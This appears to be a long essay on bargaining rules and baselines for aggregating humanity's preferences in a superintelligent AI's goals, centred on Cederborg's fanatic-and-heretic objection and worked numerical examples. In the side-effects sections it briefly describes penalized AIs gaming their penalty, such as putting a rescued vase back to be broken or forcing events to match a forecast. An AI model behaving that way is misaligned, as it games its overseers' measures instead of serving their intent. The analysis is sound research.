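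A lottery among members also gives weight to numbers. If a tenth of the members want the same thing, there is a one-in-ten chance that one of them is chosen. Aziz and colleagues contrast this with an egalitarian rule that raises the lowest utilities first, under which a hundred people with identical wishes count for no more than one. They also describe a variant of the random dictator that handles ties by having each person pick, from the outcomes they like, the ones that the most other people also like. A designer could use the same principle to decide how an indifferent dictator would treat strangers.

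Bogomolnaia and colleagues proved that no rule can provide this guarantee while also being efficient and never rewarding a lie. Aziz and colleagues give a small example in which the egalitarian rule rewards a lie. Three members are choosing between meeting times a, b and c. Ana can attend a or b, Ben only b, and Cara only c. The rule splits the meetings equally between b and c, so Ana attends half of them. If she claims that she can attend only a, the rule gives each time a third of the meetings, and she attends two thirds. Duddy (2015), in *Fair sharing under dichotomous preferences*, objected that the individual guarantee also allows unfair rules, and proposed that every subgroup should have a fair chance that at least one of its members likes the result. But a rule can meet that requirement while also being efficient, treating people equally and never rewarding a lie only if there are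 at most four people or at most three outcomes.

Bargaining theorists have a similar standard called midpoint domination, which requires a solution to give each of n parties at least 1/n of its best possible payoff. Rachmilevitch (2014), in *Randomized dictatorship and the Kalai–Smorodinsky bargaining solution*, notes that the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both improve on tossing a coin to decide which of two players gets their way. Most bargaining solutions meet the standard, according to a survey by William Thomson cited in *Lindahl Equilibrium as a Collective Choice Rule* (2020). Karos and Rachmilevitch (2025), in *Axiomatic bargaining theory*, list midpoint domination among five axioms they call uncontroversial.

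The value of such a guarantee depends on what counts as zero. In the club, the worst that can happen to a member is missing a meeting. But if zero is the worst thing a superintelligent AI could do to someone, an outcome 1/n of the way from there to their best outcome may still be horrific.

### Fanatics and heretics

Cederborg's objection to parliamentary CEV rests on this possibility. *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV* (Cederborg, 2023) assumes that the AI works exactly as intended, that every delegate represents its person perfectly, and that the delegates hold a single vote on which AI should take over. It assumes a single vote because separate votes could leave the AI preferring A to B, B to C and C to A.

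A tiny number of the people in Cederborg's example are fanatics who regard everyone else as heretics. They want the AI to hurt the heretics as much as it can, which he calls the maximum punishment. They sincerely believe heretics deserve this, so they aren't inventing a threat to improve their bargaining position (deliberate threats are a separate problem). But they would give up a small chance of the maximum punishment for a large chance of a lesser one.

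The delegates treat the vote as a lottery, so the fanatics' few votes seem to carry a real risk of the maximum punishment. The heretics' delegates can remove that risk only by offering the fanatics something they prefer to the lottery, such as the lesser punishment. If the heretics prefer a certain lesser punishment to a small chance of the maximum, their delegates represent them properly by voting for it. The AI then carries out the lesser punishment, even though no lottery was going to take place and the fanatics could never have won a real vote.

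The lesser punishment can be almost unlimited. For each heretic, Cederborg imagines the AI creating 10¹⁵ minds that the heretic cares about as much as possible, and tormenting them for 10¹⁵ subjective years. The heretics would still accept this if a clever enough AI could devise something far worse.

Newberry and Ord argued that their parliament resists fanaticism because a theory cannot gain influence simply by treating everything as enormously important. They are right about that, since rescaling a party's utilities changes nothing. But the fanatics' influence comes from how badly everyone else would fare if a fanatic won, and limiting the fanatics' own scale doesn't change that.

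### Yudkowsky's 1 percent

Yudkowsky expressed the objection in numbers in a note he added to the Arbital page in 2023. Suppose 1 percent of people would, if they had control, create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. Any other dictator would create a future worth +1 to everyone. Having nothing, neither benefit nor harm, is worth 0. An ordinary person's baseline is then

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

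If the 1 percent got the entire future in return for promising to do no harm, everyone else would get 0. Ordinary people's delegates would count this as an improvement on the lottery, which is worth −0.01 to them.

In general, if a fraction p of people want to inflict a harm of H, and every other dictator would give everyone g, an ordinary person's baseline is (1 − p)g − pH. It is negative when

H / g > (1 − p) / p

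The threshold is 99 for 1 percent, 999 for one person in a thousand, and only 4 for one person in five. A commenter on Cederborg's post suggested an example with some cake and five people, one of them a sadist who likes spanking. If a spanking is more than four times as bad as a fair slice of cake is good, the other four would let the sadist have the whole cake.

Hostile people gain influence well before the threshold is reached. The table uses the same 1 percent and benefit of +1, and assumes that a person's utility is proportional to their share of the future.

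| Harm the 1 percent want (H) | Ordinary person's baseline | The most that ordinary people would concede |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 1 percent of the future |
| 10 | 0.89 | 11 percent |
| 50 | 0.49 | 51 percent |
| 99 | 0 | all of it |
| 1,000 | −9.01 | all of it, and harm worth 9.01 each |

If the 1 percent don't want to hurt anyone, they can get a share proportional to their numbers. In the last row, ordinary people would accept actual suffering, as the heretics do in Cederborg's example.

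### Would the 1 percent accept?

A deal also has to satisfy the hostile minority. Set a hostile person's utility at 0 for the future that other people would choose. Let F be the value to them of their hell, and G the value of owning the whole future without hurting anyone. Their baseline is 0.01F, so they accept the harmless takeover only if

G ≥ 0.01F

In other words, owning everything must be worth at least a hundredth as much to them as the hell they would create.

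Someone who wanted the exact opposite of what everyone else wants would refuse. If their utility is the ordinary person's with the sign changed, their baseline is 0.01 × 100 − 0.99 × 1 = 0.01, and a harmless takeover is worth 0. No deal could please both sides, because anything better than the lottery for one would be worse for the other. The people who can exploit this baseline are those who want to hurt others but would settle for something else, such as wealth or a milder punishment.

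Both sides would accept many different agreements, and the bargaining rule determines which one the AI chooses. If one person out of 100 is hostile, and H and F both equal 100, the hostile person's baseline is 1, so a harmless deal has to give that person at least 1/G of the future.

| Value of the whole future to the hostile person (G) | Smallest share they accept | Share under Nash | Share under Kalai-Smorodinsky |
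|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2 percent | 3 percent | 51 percent |
| 1.2 | 83 percent | 84 percent | 92 percent |

The Nash solution multiplies the gains of all 99 ordinary people, so it keeps the hostile person close to the minimum they will accept. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives each person the same fraction of their largest possible gain, so the number of people on each side makes no difference. Under both rules, the person in the second row gets far more because they value little apart from the harm, so satisfying them takes larger concessions from everyone else.

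The Nash solution stops protecting the majority if the possible harm is great enough. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt worked out when this solution gives an unlikely moral theory everything it asks for. Their condition compares the ratio of the two sides' weights with what each side stands to gain and lose. Here, provided the hostile person prefers the harmless takeover to the lottery, it is certain to hold if

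0.01 / 0.99 > 1 / (0.01H − 0.99)

The 1 on the right is what an ordinary person loses by giving up the future, and the expression below it is how much better off they still are than under the lottery. The inequality holds when H is above 9,999. In general, if a fraction p of people are hostile, the threshold is 1/p² − 1. Ordinary people will therefore consider a complete surrender once the harm is about 1/p times the benefit. Once the harm is about 1/p² times the benefit, the Nash solution selects that surrender or something worse for them.

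### Yudkowsky's concession

Yudkowsky accepted the objection in a note crediting Cederborg, and called the problem more than sufficient reason not to start negotiations from a random dictator. He wrote that anyone who could not reliably see the problem, "potentially including Eliezer", was not reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that unenhanced humans probably shouldn't attempt it anyway. According to Cederborg, the Arbital page had pointed to Bostrom's parliament since 2016.

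Yudkowsky traced the problem to what he calls negative skew, meaning that the same resources can do a person far more harm than good. A commenter on Cederborg's post questioned whether this would stay true. Evolved beings can suffer more intensely than they can enjoy themselves, but minds designed for well-being might have a more balanced range. If the worst harm were only as bad as the best future is good, the 1 percent in Yudkowsky's example could obtain at most 2 percent of the future, twice their share of the population but not catastrophic.

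The same reader doubted that there would be any fanatics in the parliament, arguing that people who advocate eternal torment are confused and would give up the idea after the reflection that CEV assumes. This is a reasonable hope, but the design would depend on it being true of almost everyone, because the few exceptions would have the most influence. Cederborg replied that in any population, religious or not, parliamentary CEV gives the largest bonus to whichever members are most determined to hurt the others, even if the whole group is fairly mild. Rarity does help. If one person in a million is a fanatic, the harm they want would have to be a million times as great as the benefit before other people would surrender everything. How much safety that provides depends on the worst thing a superintelligent AI could do, and nobody has a good estimate of that.

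### Why moral theories are safer parties

The lottery is less dangerous in its original setting, partly because the person using the parliament controls who sits in it. Newberry and Ord give each theory seats according to how likely the person thinks it is, so someone who finds the view that heretics deserve torture absurd can give it almost no seats. CEV gives every living person a delegate regardless of their values, and a designer who excluded people because of their values would give up much of CEV's appeal.

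The range of options is also narrower. Newberry and Ord recommend using common sense to choose which motions the delegates vote on, instead of including every possible one. Kira's delegates choose between three dinners, and none of them can propose something designed to be as bad as possible by another theory's standards. In parliamentary CEV, the delegates' options include everything a superintelligent AI could bring about.

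A person who loses in parliamentary CEV may also suffer as a result, which a theory can't. If Kira orders the pie, she has acted wrongly according to the theory that forbids pork, but the theory itself isn't harmed.

A moral parliament could still go wrong in the same way. If Kira gave 1 percent of her seats to a theory whose favourite option horrified all the other delegates, and that option were on the agenda, those delegates would have the same reason to make concessions as Cederborg's heretics. But she could look at the result, decide that she had given the theory too many seats and take its seats away. If a superintelligent AI had already acted on its parliament's decision, there might be no chance to correct the mistake.

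### What happens without the lottery

The obvious fix is to tell the delegates the truth, that the option with the most votes will win. The 1 percent would then have no hope of creating their hell, and nobody would need to offer them concessions to give it up. But Cederborg points out that any united majority, however narrow, could then do anything it liked to everyone else. Bostrom introduced the lottery to solve this problem.

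Under majority rule, the baseline of anyone outside a winning coalition is whatever that coalition would do to them. The 51 percent in Cederborg's voting example can already get everything they want, so the minority has nothing to offer them. With the lottery, the minority's delegates seem to have a 49 percent chance of control, and they can trade some of it for safety. They should not have to give up much, because the majority barely cares about the harm. The lottery therefore protects best against weak hostility, even when many people share it, and worst against intense hostility from a few.

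Other repairs keep the lottery. Davidad's variant limits what the winner could choose, and Cederborg would have the AI ignore hostile preferences about a person unless that person approves of counting them.

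## What would happen without the AI as the baseline

Instead of using an imaginary lottery, a designer could set each person's baseline at what they would have without the AI. Then nobody could complain that the AI had made them worse off. But people use "without the AI" for at least four different things:

- life as it is today
- the future if nobody builds a superintelligence
- the future if developers build this AI and it does nothing
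- everyone's death, because someone else would build an AI that kills us all

Researchers have already considered the first three candidates in work on side effects, the unwanted changes an AI makes while carrying out a task. A common remedy is to penalize the AI for how far the world departs from a baseline state. That baseline describes the world, whereas a bargain needs a utility for each person, but the choice between the candidates is much the same in both cases.

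### Life as it is today

Using the present as the baseline requires the least forecasting, because a designer can measure how well off people are now. But it lets anyone block an outcome that would leave them worse off than today, so the people with the most to lose can block the most outcomes.

The problem with using the starting state as the baseline is that the world changes even if the AI does nothing. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a simulated sushi restaurant, where a conveyor belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The AI only has to cross the room, which it can do just as quickly without touching the dish. But if it is penalized for differences from the starting state, it takes the dish off the belt, because the dish can't be restored once the customer has eaten it.

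If a bargain guarantees everyone at least what they have now, a shopkeeper who is about to lose customers to a better shop across the road could block every outcome in which that happens, even though the AI had nothing to do with it. These guarantees can also conflict, because the AI cannot recreate today's world and there may be no future in which everyone keeps what they have now.

### The future without superintelligence

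If the baseline is the future without superintelligence, the shopkeeper loses that veto because the better shop would have opened anyway. But the designer then has to forecast decades of history for every person.

That history is not particularly safe. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, points out that 170,000 people die every day, and he puts the average person's remaining life at about 40 years. He supposes that a successful superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, which would give a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Take someone who cares only about how long they can expect to live, and who has L years left without the AI. They would accept a plan that has a probability x of killing everyone at once if

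(1 − x) × 1,400 ≥ L

People who care only about their expected years of life would accept any risk of death up to 97 percent if they had 40 years left. A patient with one year left would accept up to 99.9 percent. For such people, this baseline therefore blocks much less than one might expect. The limit also depends on the benefit. If the AI could extend the average person's remaining life from 40 years to only 60, the limit would be 33 percent. Most people are more cautious, and Bostrom observes that few would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining life or killed them immediately.

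The forecast can change these limits a lot. In one scenario Bostrom considers, death rates double shortly before superintelligence arrives, perhaps because weaker AI helps people make bioweapons. L then falls to 20, and the person accepts a risk of almost 99 percent. In another, a medical breakthrough achieves the full 1,400 years without superintelligence, and the person then blocks any plan that carries any risk.

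A designer also has to decide why nobody builds a superintelligence in this imagined future. If it turns out to be technically impossible, life might go on much as before. If governments ban it, they may need strong controls to enforce the ban, and Bostrom lists a slide towards totalitarianism among the possible results. A dissident would have a much lower baseline in the world with the ban.

Armstrong and Levinstein (2017), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, make the comparison more exact by imagining an AI that turns on only if a signal passes along a wire through an unstable gas. The gas has a tiny chance of interrupting the signal, and the AI compares the actual world with the one where the signal was interrupted. But they note that if the signal failed, people would probably try again. If the baseline included that second attempt, it would largely consist of what the AI was going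 to do anyway, so the designer would have to make the AI ignore later attempts.

Even then, small accidents can have large effects. In one of their examples, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter, who gets apricots instead of biscuits and goes on to decide a very close election. Someone's career might depend on that breakfast, but it would be odd to give that person a veto because of it, so baselines of this kind have to be averages over many possible histories.

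### The future if the AI does nothing

In *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021) distinguish an AI that is present but inactive from one that was never deployed, because an AI's mere presence can influence what happens. For instance, a rival government might attack an idle superintelligence or rush to build its own.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues give the example of an AI driving a car on a motorway. If an AI already runs the hospitals and the power grid, everyone's baseline is whatever happens when it stops. The more people depend on the AI, the worse that baseline is for them and the less they can block.

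This gets worse if the designer recalculates the baseline as the AI goes along. Krakovna and colleagues discuss a stepwise version, which compares each action with doing nothing at that moment. It makes sense for penalties, because it removes an incentive for the AI to undo its own work. In their example, an AI rescues a vase from a conveyor belt, collects its reward, and then puts the vase back to be broken, as would have happened without the AI. But a stepwise baseline would be a poor choice for a bargain. Suppose an AI takes over farming and everybody eats better. If it did nothing at the next step, there would be a famine, so people are guaranteed only that they will be no worse off than in a famine.

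An AI penalized for changing what would have happened without it can have an incentive to break a vase it has just rescued. A bargain with the same baseline doesn't create this incentive, because it forbids only changes that leave some party worse off than they would have been without the AI. But a potter who would have sold a replacement vase could block the rescue, because he would lose the sale.

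### A rich, a poor and a terminally ill person

The table uses invented numbers to show how three people might fare under the four baselines. Death is worth 0 to each person, and the AI can divide a total of 150 among them in any way. In each cell, the first number is the person's baseline and the second is what they get under the Nash solution, which here gives each person their baseline plus a third of what remains of the 150 after subtracting all three baselines.

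| Baseline | Rich person | Poor person | Terminally ill person | Left to bargain over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life as it is today | 60 → 80 | 20 → 40 | 10 → 30 | 60 |
| No superintelligence | 54 → 77 | 24 → 47 | 3 → 26 | 69 |
| This AI does nothing | 45 → 76 | 12 → 43 | 0 → 31 | 93 |
| Everyone dies | 0 → 50 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 50 | 150 |

The poor person's prospects improve without superintelligence because wages are rising, while the patient's get worse. In the third row, the hospital already depends on the AI, and the patient dies as soon as the AI stops.

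An equal division would give each person 50. The rich person blocks it in the first two rows. In the third row nobody blocks it, but the rich person still gets 76 because their higher baseline gives them leverage. The division is equal only in the last row.

The patient does worst when the baseline is the future without superintelligence, because that baseline takes full account of their illness. Bostrom argues that people who are old, sick or poor have the least to lose from superintelligence and the most to gain, and he considers giving their interests extra weight for that reason. The bargain instead gives the patient less because they have almost nothing to fall back on. If the baselines served only as floors and gains counted from 0, the patient would get 45, 48, 50 and 50 in the four rows, so most of the patient's loss comes from bargaining leverage.

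### A dictator who can harm nobody

The best-known proposal to use the world without superintelligence as the baseline came from David Dalrymple, who writes as davidad and is a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. *A list of core AI safety problems* (davidad, 2023) proposes keeping a powerful AI in a box and letting out only plans for limited tasks, such as supplying clean water, along with proof that each plan meets a safety specification. He thinks that anyone who uses AI to change the world on a large scale has an ethical duty to come as close as possible to a fair Pareto improvement for all citizens. His practical reason is that engineers and governments need to be able to work together without hiding their goals. Each would contribute their own model of the world and their own specification, and the AI would look for the Nash solution relative to a random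 dictator.

Cederborg replied with his objection about fanatics and heretics. Davidad answered that the lottery winner would choose only among Pareto improvements on a world with no superintelligence. Each person's baseline for the negotiation is then their average result from this restricted lottery, and the AI picks the Nash bargaining solution from the same set of Pareto improvements.

The filter rules out torture because the victims would have been better off without a superintelligence. So nobody has to offer fanatics anything to prevent it.

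This makes a great difference to Yudkowsky's example of the hostile 1 percent, where ordinary people would have surrendered the whole future to avoid an unrestricted lottery. Now suppose that the world without superintelligence is worth 0 to them. The worst a hostile dictator can do is leave them at 0, so their baseline is

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × 0 = 0.99

and they would concede at most 1 percent of the future.

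The filter has to apply to each possible outcome, not just to expected utilities. Otherwise a fanatic could choose a plan with a 1 percent chance of a hell worth −50 and a 99 percent chance of a benefit worth 0.51. The plan would pass because its expected utility is just above 0.

The heretics also need baselines of their own. Cederborg imagines a bargain between two people, a fanatic who considers half of humanity heretical and an altruist who wants people to have good lives on average. Every deal that both of them accept makes the heretics' lives worse and everyone else's much better. If all the heretics are parties to the bargain, they can block those deals. But then the fanatics are parties too, and they may regard any AI that leaves heretics unpunished as worse than no AI. Cederborg concludes that there might be no deal that everyone would accept.

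The forecast is easier in davidad's setting than in CEV. His AI works on limited tasks and has a timer that shuts it down, so the designer only needs to forecast what would happen before then. *A list of core AI safety problems* also proposes penalizing plans that move the world away from a status quo in which no powerful AI acts. Davidad saw that an AI could reduce this penalty by forcing events to follow the forecast, much as the AI in the sushi restaurant stops the customer from eating. He therefore wants the AI's model to leave human behaviour largely open, without even assigning probabilities to what people will do. With such a model, the AI's surest way to keep people close to what they would have done is to leave them alone.

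### Everyone's death

Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, proposed a much lower baseline in 2021. She imagined a bargain between all the users of a powerful AI, with everyone's death as the disagreement point. She reasoned that if nobody builds an AI with good goals, somebody will probably build one with bad goals that kills everyone. The bargain therefore assures each user of an outcome no worse than death.

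A designer who accepts this premise has very little else to forecast. The designer doesn't need to predict who would have been rich in 2060, because wealth doesn't raise anyone's baseline. Most people can block only outcomes they consider worse than everyone dying.

This baseline still allows many bad outcomes, because people want to live even when life is hard. In a study Bostrom cites, more than two thirds of hospital patients aged 80 and over would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. People who value life that much would presumably prefer considerable hardship to death, so the baseline doesn't protect them from that hardship.

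If everyone would die without the AI, guaranteeing people an outcome no worse than that baseline may not protect their lives, because people who care about others can consider everyone's death worse than their own. Most parents do, so if the AI killed a parent who would die to save their children and spared the children, that parent would still be above the baseline.

Kosoy intended people to end up far above the floor. She hoped each user would get something like a private utopia, in which nobody could simulate another existing person without that person's consent. Whether users get that depends on how the bargain divides the gains above death, and she worried about how this division would treat famous and infamous people whom millions of others would like to harm.

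Suppose a million people would enjoy seeing a certain celebrity mistreated. If everyone leaves the celebrity alone, all of them have a utility of 100, measured from death at 0. The worst mistreatment would reduce the celebrity to 0 and raise each of the others to 100.01. Let x be the amount of mistreatment, from 0 to 1. The Nash solution maximizes

100(1 − x) × (100 + 0.01x)^1,000,000

which happens when x is about 0.99. The celebrity is left with about 1, barely better than death, so that a million people can each have a benefit they would hardly notice. With fewer than 10,000 such people, the Nash solution would leave the celebrity alone.

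Kosoy expected the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution to do better because it in effect maximizes a minimum over all users. The million already have 99.99 percent of their largest possible gain without any mistreatment, and since the solution gives everyone the same fraction of their largest possible gain, the celebrity gets about 99.99 percent too.

She added a caveat about users whose best possible outcomes differ enormously. If the worst mistreatment would double the others' utility from 100 to 200, leaving the celebrity alone would give them only half of their largest possible gain. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would then reduce the celebrity's utility to about 67, even if only one person felt that way. Because the solution ignores how many people share a preference, it helps a lone fanatic as well as a celebrity with a million mild enemies. Kosoy later added a preliminary round of bargaining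 to deal with preferences about other people.

### People who prefer extinction

Everyone's death is a low baseline only for those who regard it as a disaster. Some people think suffering matters so much more than happiness that a world with nobody in it would be better than most inhabited ones. Others think it is wrong to bring new people into existence. Someone with either view could block almost every future in which humanity survives, however pleasant it was for everyone else.

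Even if a few futures remain, a person who stands to gain little from agreement has great leverage over which one is chosen, because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, having little to gain strengthens a party's bargaining position.

Kosoy thought the designer might need to filter out users with very extreme values or limit their influence. She was willing to do this to people who would truly stick to the view that only suffering counts, though she doubted there were many. But removing everyone who is too comfortable with a breakdown could also exclude the people a designer might most want to hear from, those who have thought carefully about the worst things an AI might do and would rather risk extinction than allow them.

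Reflection might not change their minds either. Some unusual moral views are hard to reach without a lot of reflection, and an AI that extrapolated everyone's volition might find more of them.

### More protection and more blocking

Raising a person's baseline rules out more bad outcomes, but also more outcomes that other people want. No single ranking of the four worlds holds for everyone. Most people rank everyone's death lowest, while those who prefer extinction might rank it highest. The future without superintelligence gives the poor person in the table a higher baseline than the present does, and the rich person a lower one.

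The choice also depends on how likely the bad futures are. A designer who is unsure whether a rival AI would kill everyone could use an average. If p is the probability of that happening, and life would otherwise go on without superintelligence, the rich person's baseline is

(1 − p) × 54

They can block an equal division, worth 50 to them, only if p is below about 7 percent. Estimates of the danger vary far more widely. According to Bostrom, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares think superintelligence would almost certainly bring doom, while other people want to halt AI development even if the risk is only one in ten. A developer who wants fewer constraints has a reason to favour the higher estimates, because people can block less when the alternative looks worse.

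Using each person's own forecast would take that power away from the developer, but it can make the baselines impossible to satisfy together. Say two countries are competing for something worth 100, and each is 70 percent sure of winning it without a deal. Their baselines add up to 140. Each country would reject an equal split, even though at least one of them must be too optimistic.

Davidad expects that if his wider programme fails, it will most likely be because no plan satisfies the safety specification, so the AI does nothing. He thinks the specification would still allow some valuable jobs, such as having robots install solar panels without hurting animals or damaging buildings, but concedes that these would not be enough to end the period of greatest danger from AI.

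## The argument that no outcome is acceptable to everyone

If davidad's AI found no plan that met its safety specification, people could rewrite the specification and try again. But Cederborg thinks davidad's filter would remove every outcome if all of humanity were included in the bargain. He first made this argument in the discussion of *A list of core AI safety problems*, and later defended it at length against Martin Randall, a reader who kept looking for an outcome everybody could accept.

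### Six premises

The argument needs only two people. Bob (a different Bob from the one whose single favourite outcome swamped the sum of utilities) believes that anyone as powerful as a superintelligence has a duty to punish heretics. Dave is a heretic in Bob's eyes, and he strongly objects to punishment. The premises are:

1. Every living person has a baseline, which is what they would have without a superintelligence.
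2. Each baseline takes in everything the person cares about, including how other people live and who runs the world.
3. Bob prefers a world without a superintelligence to any world with one that leaves Dave unpunished.
4. Dave prefers a world without a superintelligence to any world with one that punishes him.
5. The AI has nothing to offer that would change either man's mind.
6. Both men would keep these attitudes if they knew more and had thought longer.

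Any superintelligence either punishes Dave, in which case Dave blocks the outcome, or doesn't, in which case Bob blocks it. No outcome is therefore permitted, whatever the other eight billion people want. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of its premises.

Bob objects to a ruling AI that neglects its duty to punish Dave. He would rather have no such ruler, even though nobody punishes Dave in the world without an AI either. Cederborg calls the future Bob wants to avoid a Dark Future, meaning one in which bad people, or a bad AI, gain enough power to decide humanity's path.

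Economists often discuss Pareto improvements without having to account for people like Bob. Cederborg imagines an economist, Erik, who recommends a policy because it makes everyone better off. A critic could reply that this includes heretics, and that some people would hate to see heretics' lives improve. Erik would presumably answer that economic policy doesn't have to satisfy those people, and in ordinary politics he can safely ignore them. An AI that follows the first two premises can't, because it gives each of them a veto over anything they care about enough. Those two premises are a designer's choices, while the other four are claims about what people are like.

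### Nine heretics, one fanatic and twenty cakes

Randall's first reply was that fanatics and heretics already trade with each other, so there should be deals that suit both. In his example, nine heretics and one fanatic each have a cake. An AI can make up to twenty more cakes, and it can torture people. A heretic gains 1 for each cake they get and loses 1 for each unit of torture they suffer. The fanatic gains 1 for each cake he gets and for each unit of torture the heretics suffer, but loses 1 for each cake that goes to a heretic.

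Suppose the AI gives the fanatic eleven cakes and each heretic one. Each heretic gains 1, and the fanatic gains 11 − 9 = 2. Everyone is better off than before, although Randall admitted that the division wasn't especially fair.

The example still works if the fanatic is much more hostile. Let w be his loss for each cake that goes to a heretic, and let the AI divide cakes as finely as it likes. If the heretics get h cakes between them and the fanatic gets the rest, his gain is

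(20 − h) − wh

which is positive whenever h is less than 20 / (1 + w). However large w is, the heretics can have some cake without putting the fanatic below his baseline. They just can't have much. The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions agree here, and both give each heretic 2 / (1 + w) cakes.

| Fanatic's loss per heretic's cake (w) | Most each heretic could get | Each heretic's share under both solutions | Fanatic's share |
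|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.22 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.11 | 1 | 11 |
| 9 | 0.22 | 0.2 | 18.2 |
| 99 | 0.022 | 0.02 | 19.8 |

Both solutions give Randall's division when w is 1. A fanatic who doesn't mind what the heretics get receives the same as everyone else, and one who minds intensely receives nearly everything. With a single fanatic of this kind, the permitted set shrinks to nothing only if w is infinite.

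The heretics escape torture in these deals because the fanatic doesn't want it enough. Suppose he still loses 1 for each cake a heretic gets, but gains 3 instead of 1 from each unit of torture. Under the Nash solution, the heretics then get all twenty cakes and eight units of torture. Each heretic gets 2.2 cakes and 0.9 units of torture, for a net gain of 1.3, and the fanatic gains 4. By their own values, all of them do better than under Randall's original division. The heretics' baselines don't rule out the torture, because the extra cakes outweigh it.

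### Objections with a fixed price

In the cake example, the fanatic minds less when the heretics get less. Bob's objection doesn't shrink like this, because he objects to the AI itself. To represent someone like Bob, suppose that having any AI that spares the heretics is as bad for the fanatic as losing K cakes, however the AI divides the twenty, and that he doesn't otherwise care what the heretics eat.

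If K is 10, the AI has to give him at least ten cakes before it can give the heretics any. The Nash solution gives him eleven and each heretic one. If K is 19, he gets 19.1 and each heretic gets 0.1. If K is 21, even all the cakes can't compensate him, so he blocks every division and nobody gets any.

An objection can therefore empty the permitted set if it outweighs everything the AI could offer, even if the objection is finite. Randall pointed out that a superintelligence could offer a great deal, with septillions of stars within reach. Cederborg replied that the number of options is irrelevant if one person demands something and another refuses it. That is true of people who would reject any offer, but having more to offer does win over everyone who would accept a large enough one. Cederborg's argument therefore depends on at least one person for whom no amount is enough.

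Many smaller objections can also leave no outcome that everyone accepts. If there are twenty cakes, two fanatics who each need eleven can't both be satisfied, although either could be satisfied alone. If a million people each demanded something in return for their agreement, the AI would have to meet all their demands before anyone else gained anything.

A fanatic has the most influence when the least he will accept is just within what the AI can offer. Cederborg therefore warns against simply leaving out the people who would reject every offer. He expects that some of those remaining would resemble Bob but be "just barely possible to bribe", and that they would dominate the result. He also expects that their demands would mainly be about how other people live, as in the bargain that included torture, rather than about resources. Those still in the bargain would end up barely above their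 baselines, like the heretics with a tenth of a cake each, and those left out would have no protection.

### Two fanatics who disagree

Cederborg's earliest version of the argument has two fanatics, Gregg and Jeff. Both are committed to hurting heretics, but they belong to different religions and disagree about who the heretics are. Every person is a heretic according to at least one of them. Improving anyone's life therefore makes the outcome worse for Gregg or Jeff, so the AI can't improve any life. Cederborg grants that the two have to be more extreme than Bob, in that neither would tolerate the AI even in return for more influence over the far future.

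Mutual hostility can empty the permitted set at a much lower intensity, however. Suppose that Gregg gets a cakes and Jeff gets b, and that each of them loses w for every cake the other gets. For both to gain, we need

a > wb and b > wa

Substituting the second inequality into the first gives a > w²a, which is possible only if w is less than 1. If each man minds the other's cakes as much as he enjoys his own, no division helps them both, and making more cakes doesn't change this.

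Randall's example also works only if the heretics don't mind the fanatic's good fortune. If each heretic lost a ninth of a cake's worth of utility for every cake the fanatic got, his eleven cakes would lower each heretic's utility by about 1.2 cakes' worth, more than the one cake each receives. No other division would work either. So Randall is right that a deal is possible when one person's hostility is finite, but that doesn't carry over to a population in which people resent one another.

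### Would Bob really refuse?

Randall doubted that anyone's attitude could be as rigid as Bob's. Bob tolerates other trade that benefits heretics. He would accept an AI if there were no heretics, which suggests that he doesn't object to the AI itself. And he would presumably allow an idle AI to exist in return for the torture of some heretics, so his aversion to it can't be infinite.

Cederborg answered that Bob intrinsically cares who decides the fate of the world, and that many people care how an outcome comes about as well as what it is. He also argued that Bob's morality consists of ordinary parts. Most people think a trained firefighter has special duties at a burning building. People can see someone as deeply unethical for witnessing a serious crime and not calling the police when it would be safe to do so. Some people condemn anyone who gets along with a bad person, and some who say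 heretics deserve hell surely mean it. Cederborg expects many fanatics to back down when they face real danger, but his argument requires only one who doesn't.

Each of the parts is familiar, but we can't infer from that how often they occur together in someone who refuses every offer. If one person in a billion were like Bob, a population of eight billion would contain about eight such people, and the chance of there being none would be about 0.03 percent. If only one in a hundred billion were, the chance of there being none would be 92 percent. We can't tell which rate is closer to the truth because nobody has data on attitudes that rare.

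These figures also depend on people's views being independent, which they may not be after extrapolation. If careful reflection undermines the belief that heretics deserve punishment, it might do so in everyone, and then the size of the population would make no difference. Randall suggested that heresy might mean nothing once everyone knew the truth about the universe. He also put a 20 percent chance on such beliefs not surviving extrapolation for other reasons, such as the discovery of an objective morality or an inconsistency in Bob's views.

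Cederborg expects Bob's attitude to last because it is so simple. To Bob, an AI that fails to punish Dave is unethical whatever good it does, just as a murderer remains a murderer whatever he does later. If Bob learned that an objective morality contradicted his view, he would change his mind only if he cared more about following that morality than about avoiding a Dark Future. This argument works well if Bob's hatred is a basic value. It works less well if he hates heretics because he believes a god has condemned them, since he could learn that this belief is false.

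Cederborg thinks it would be a very bad idea to choose an extrapolation method to make people like Bob more flexible, because extrapolation is hard enough without also trying to make someone harmless, and the method could have unforeseen effects on everyone else. Randall accepted that an honest method might also leave Bob with values that the present Bob would find horrific, but he thought this was a risk with every version of CEV.

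### Looking for a way round

Other solutions don't require changing Bob's values. Randall estimated a 50 percent chance that there are improvements Bob could accept. For example, the delegates could create an AI that couldn't punish Dave and so had no duty to. Or they could create many AIs of roughly human ability, each of which would improve the world without deciding its fate. Cederborg replied that, for Bob, deliberately creating an AI that can't punish is no better than refusing to punish, and that releasing many weaker AIs would also decide the fate of the world.

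Randall gave an 80 percent chance that the delegates would find some ingenious solution, since they would know everything and could think for as long as they liked. But in davidad's variant the filter runs before the delegates begin, so they would start with an empty list of options. The filter is part of the AI's goal, so the AI has no separate goal of making the list longer. If delegates could add options by cleverly reinterpreting the rules, the fanatics' delegates could add punishments the same way.

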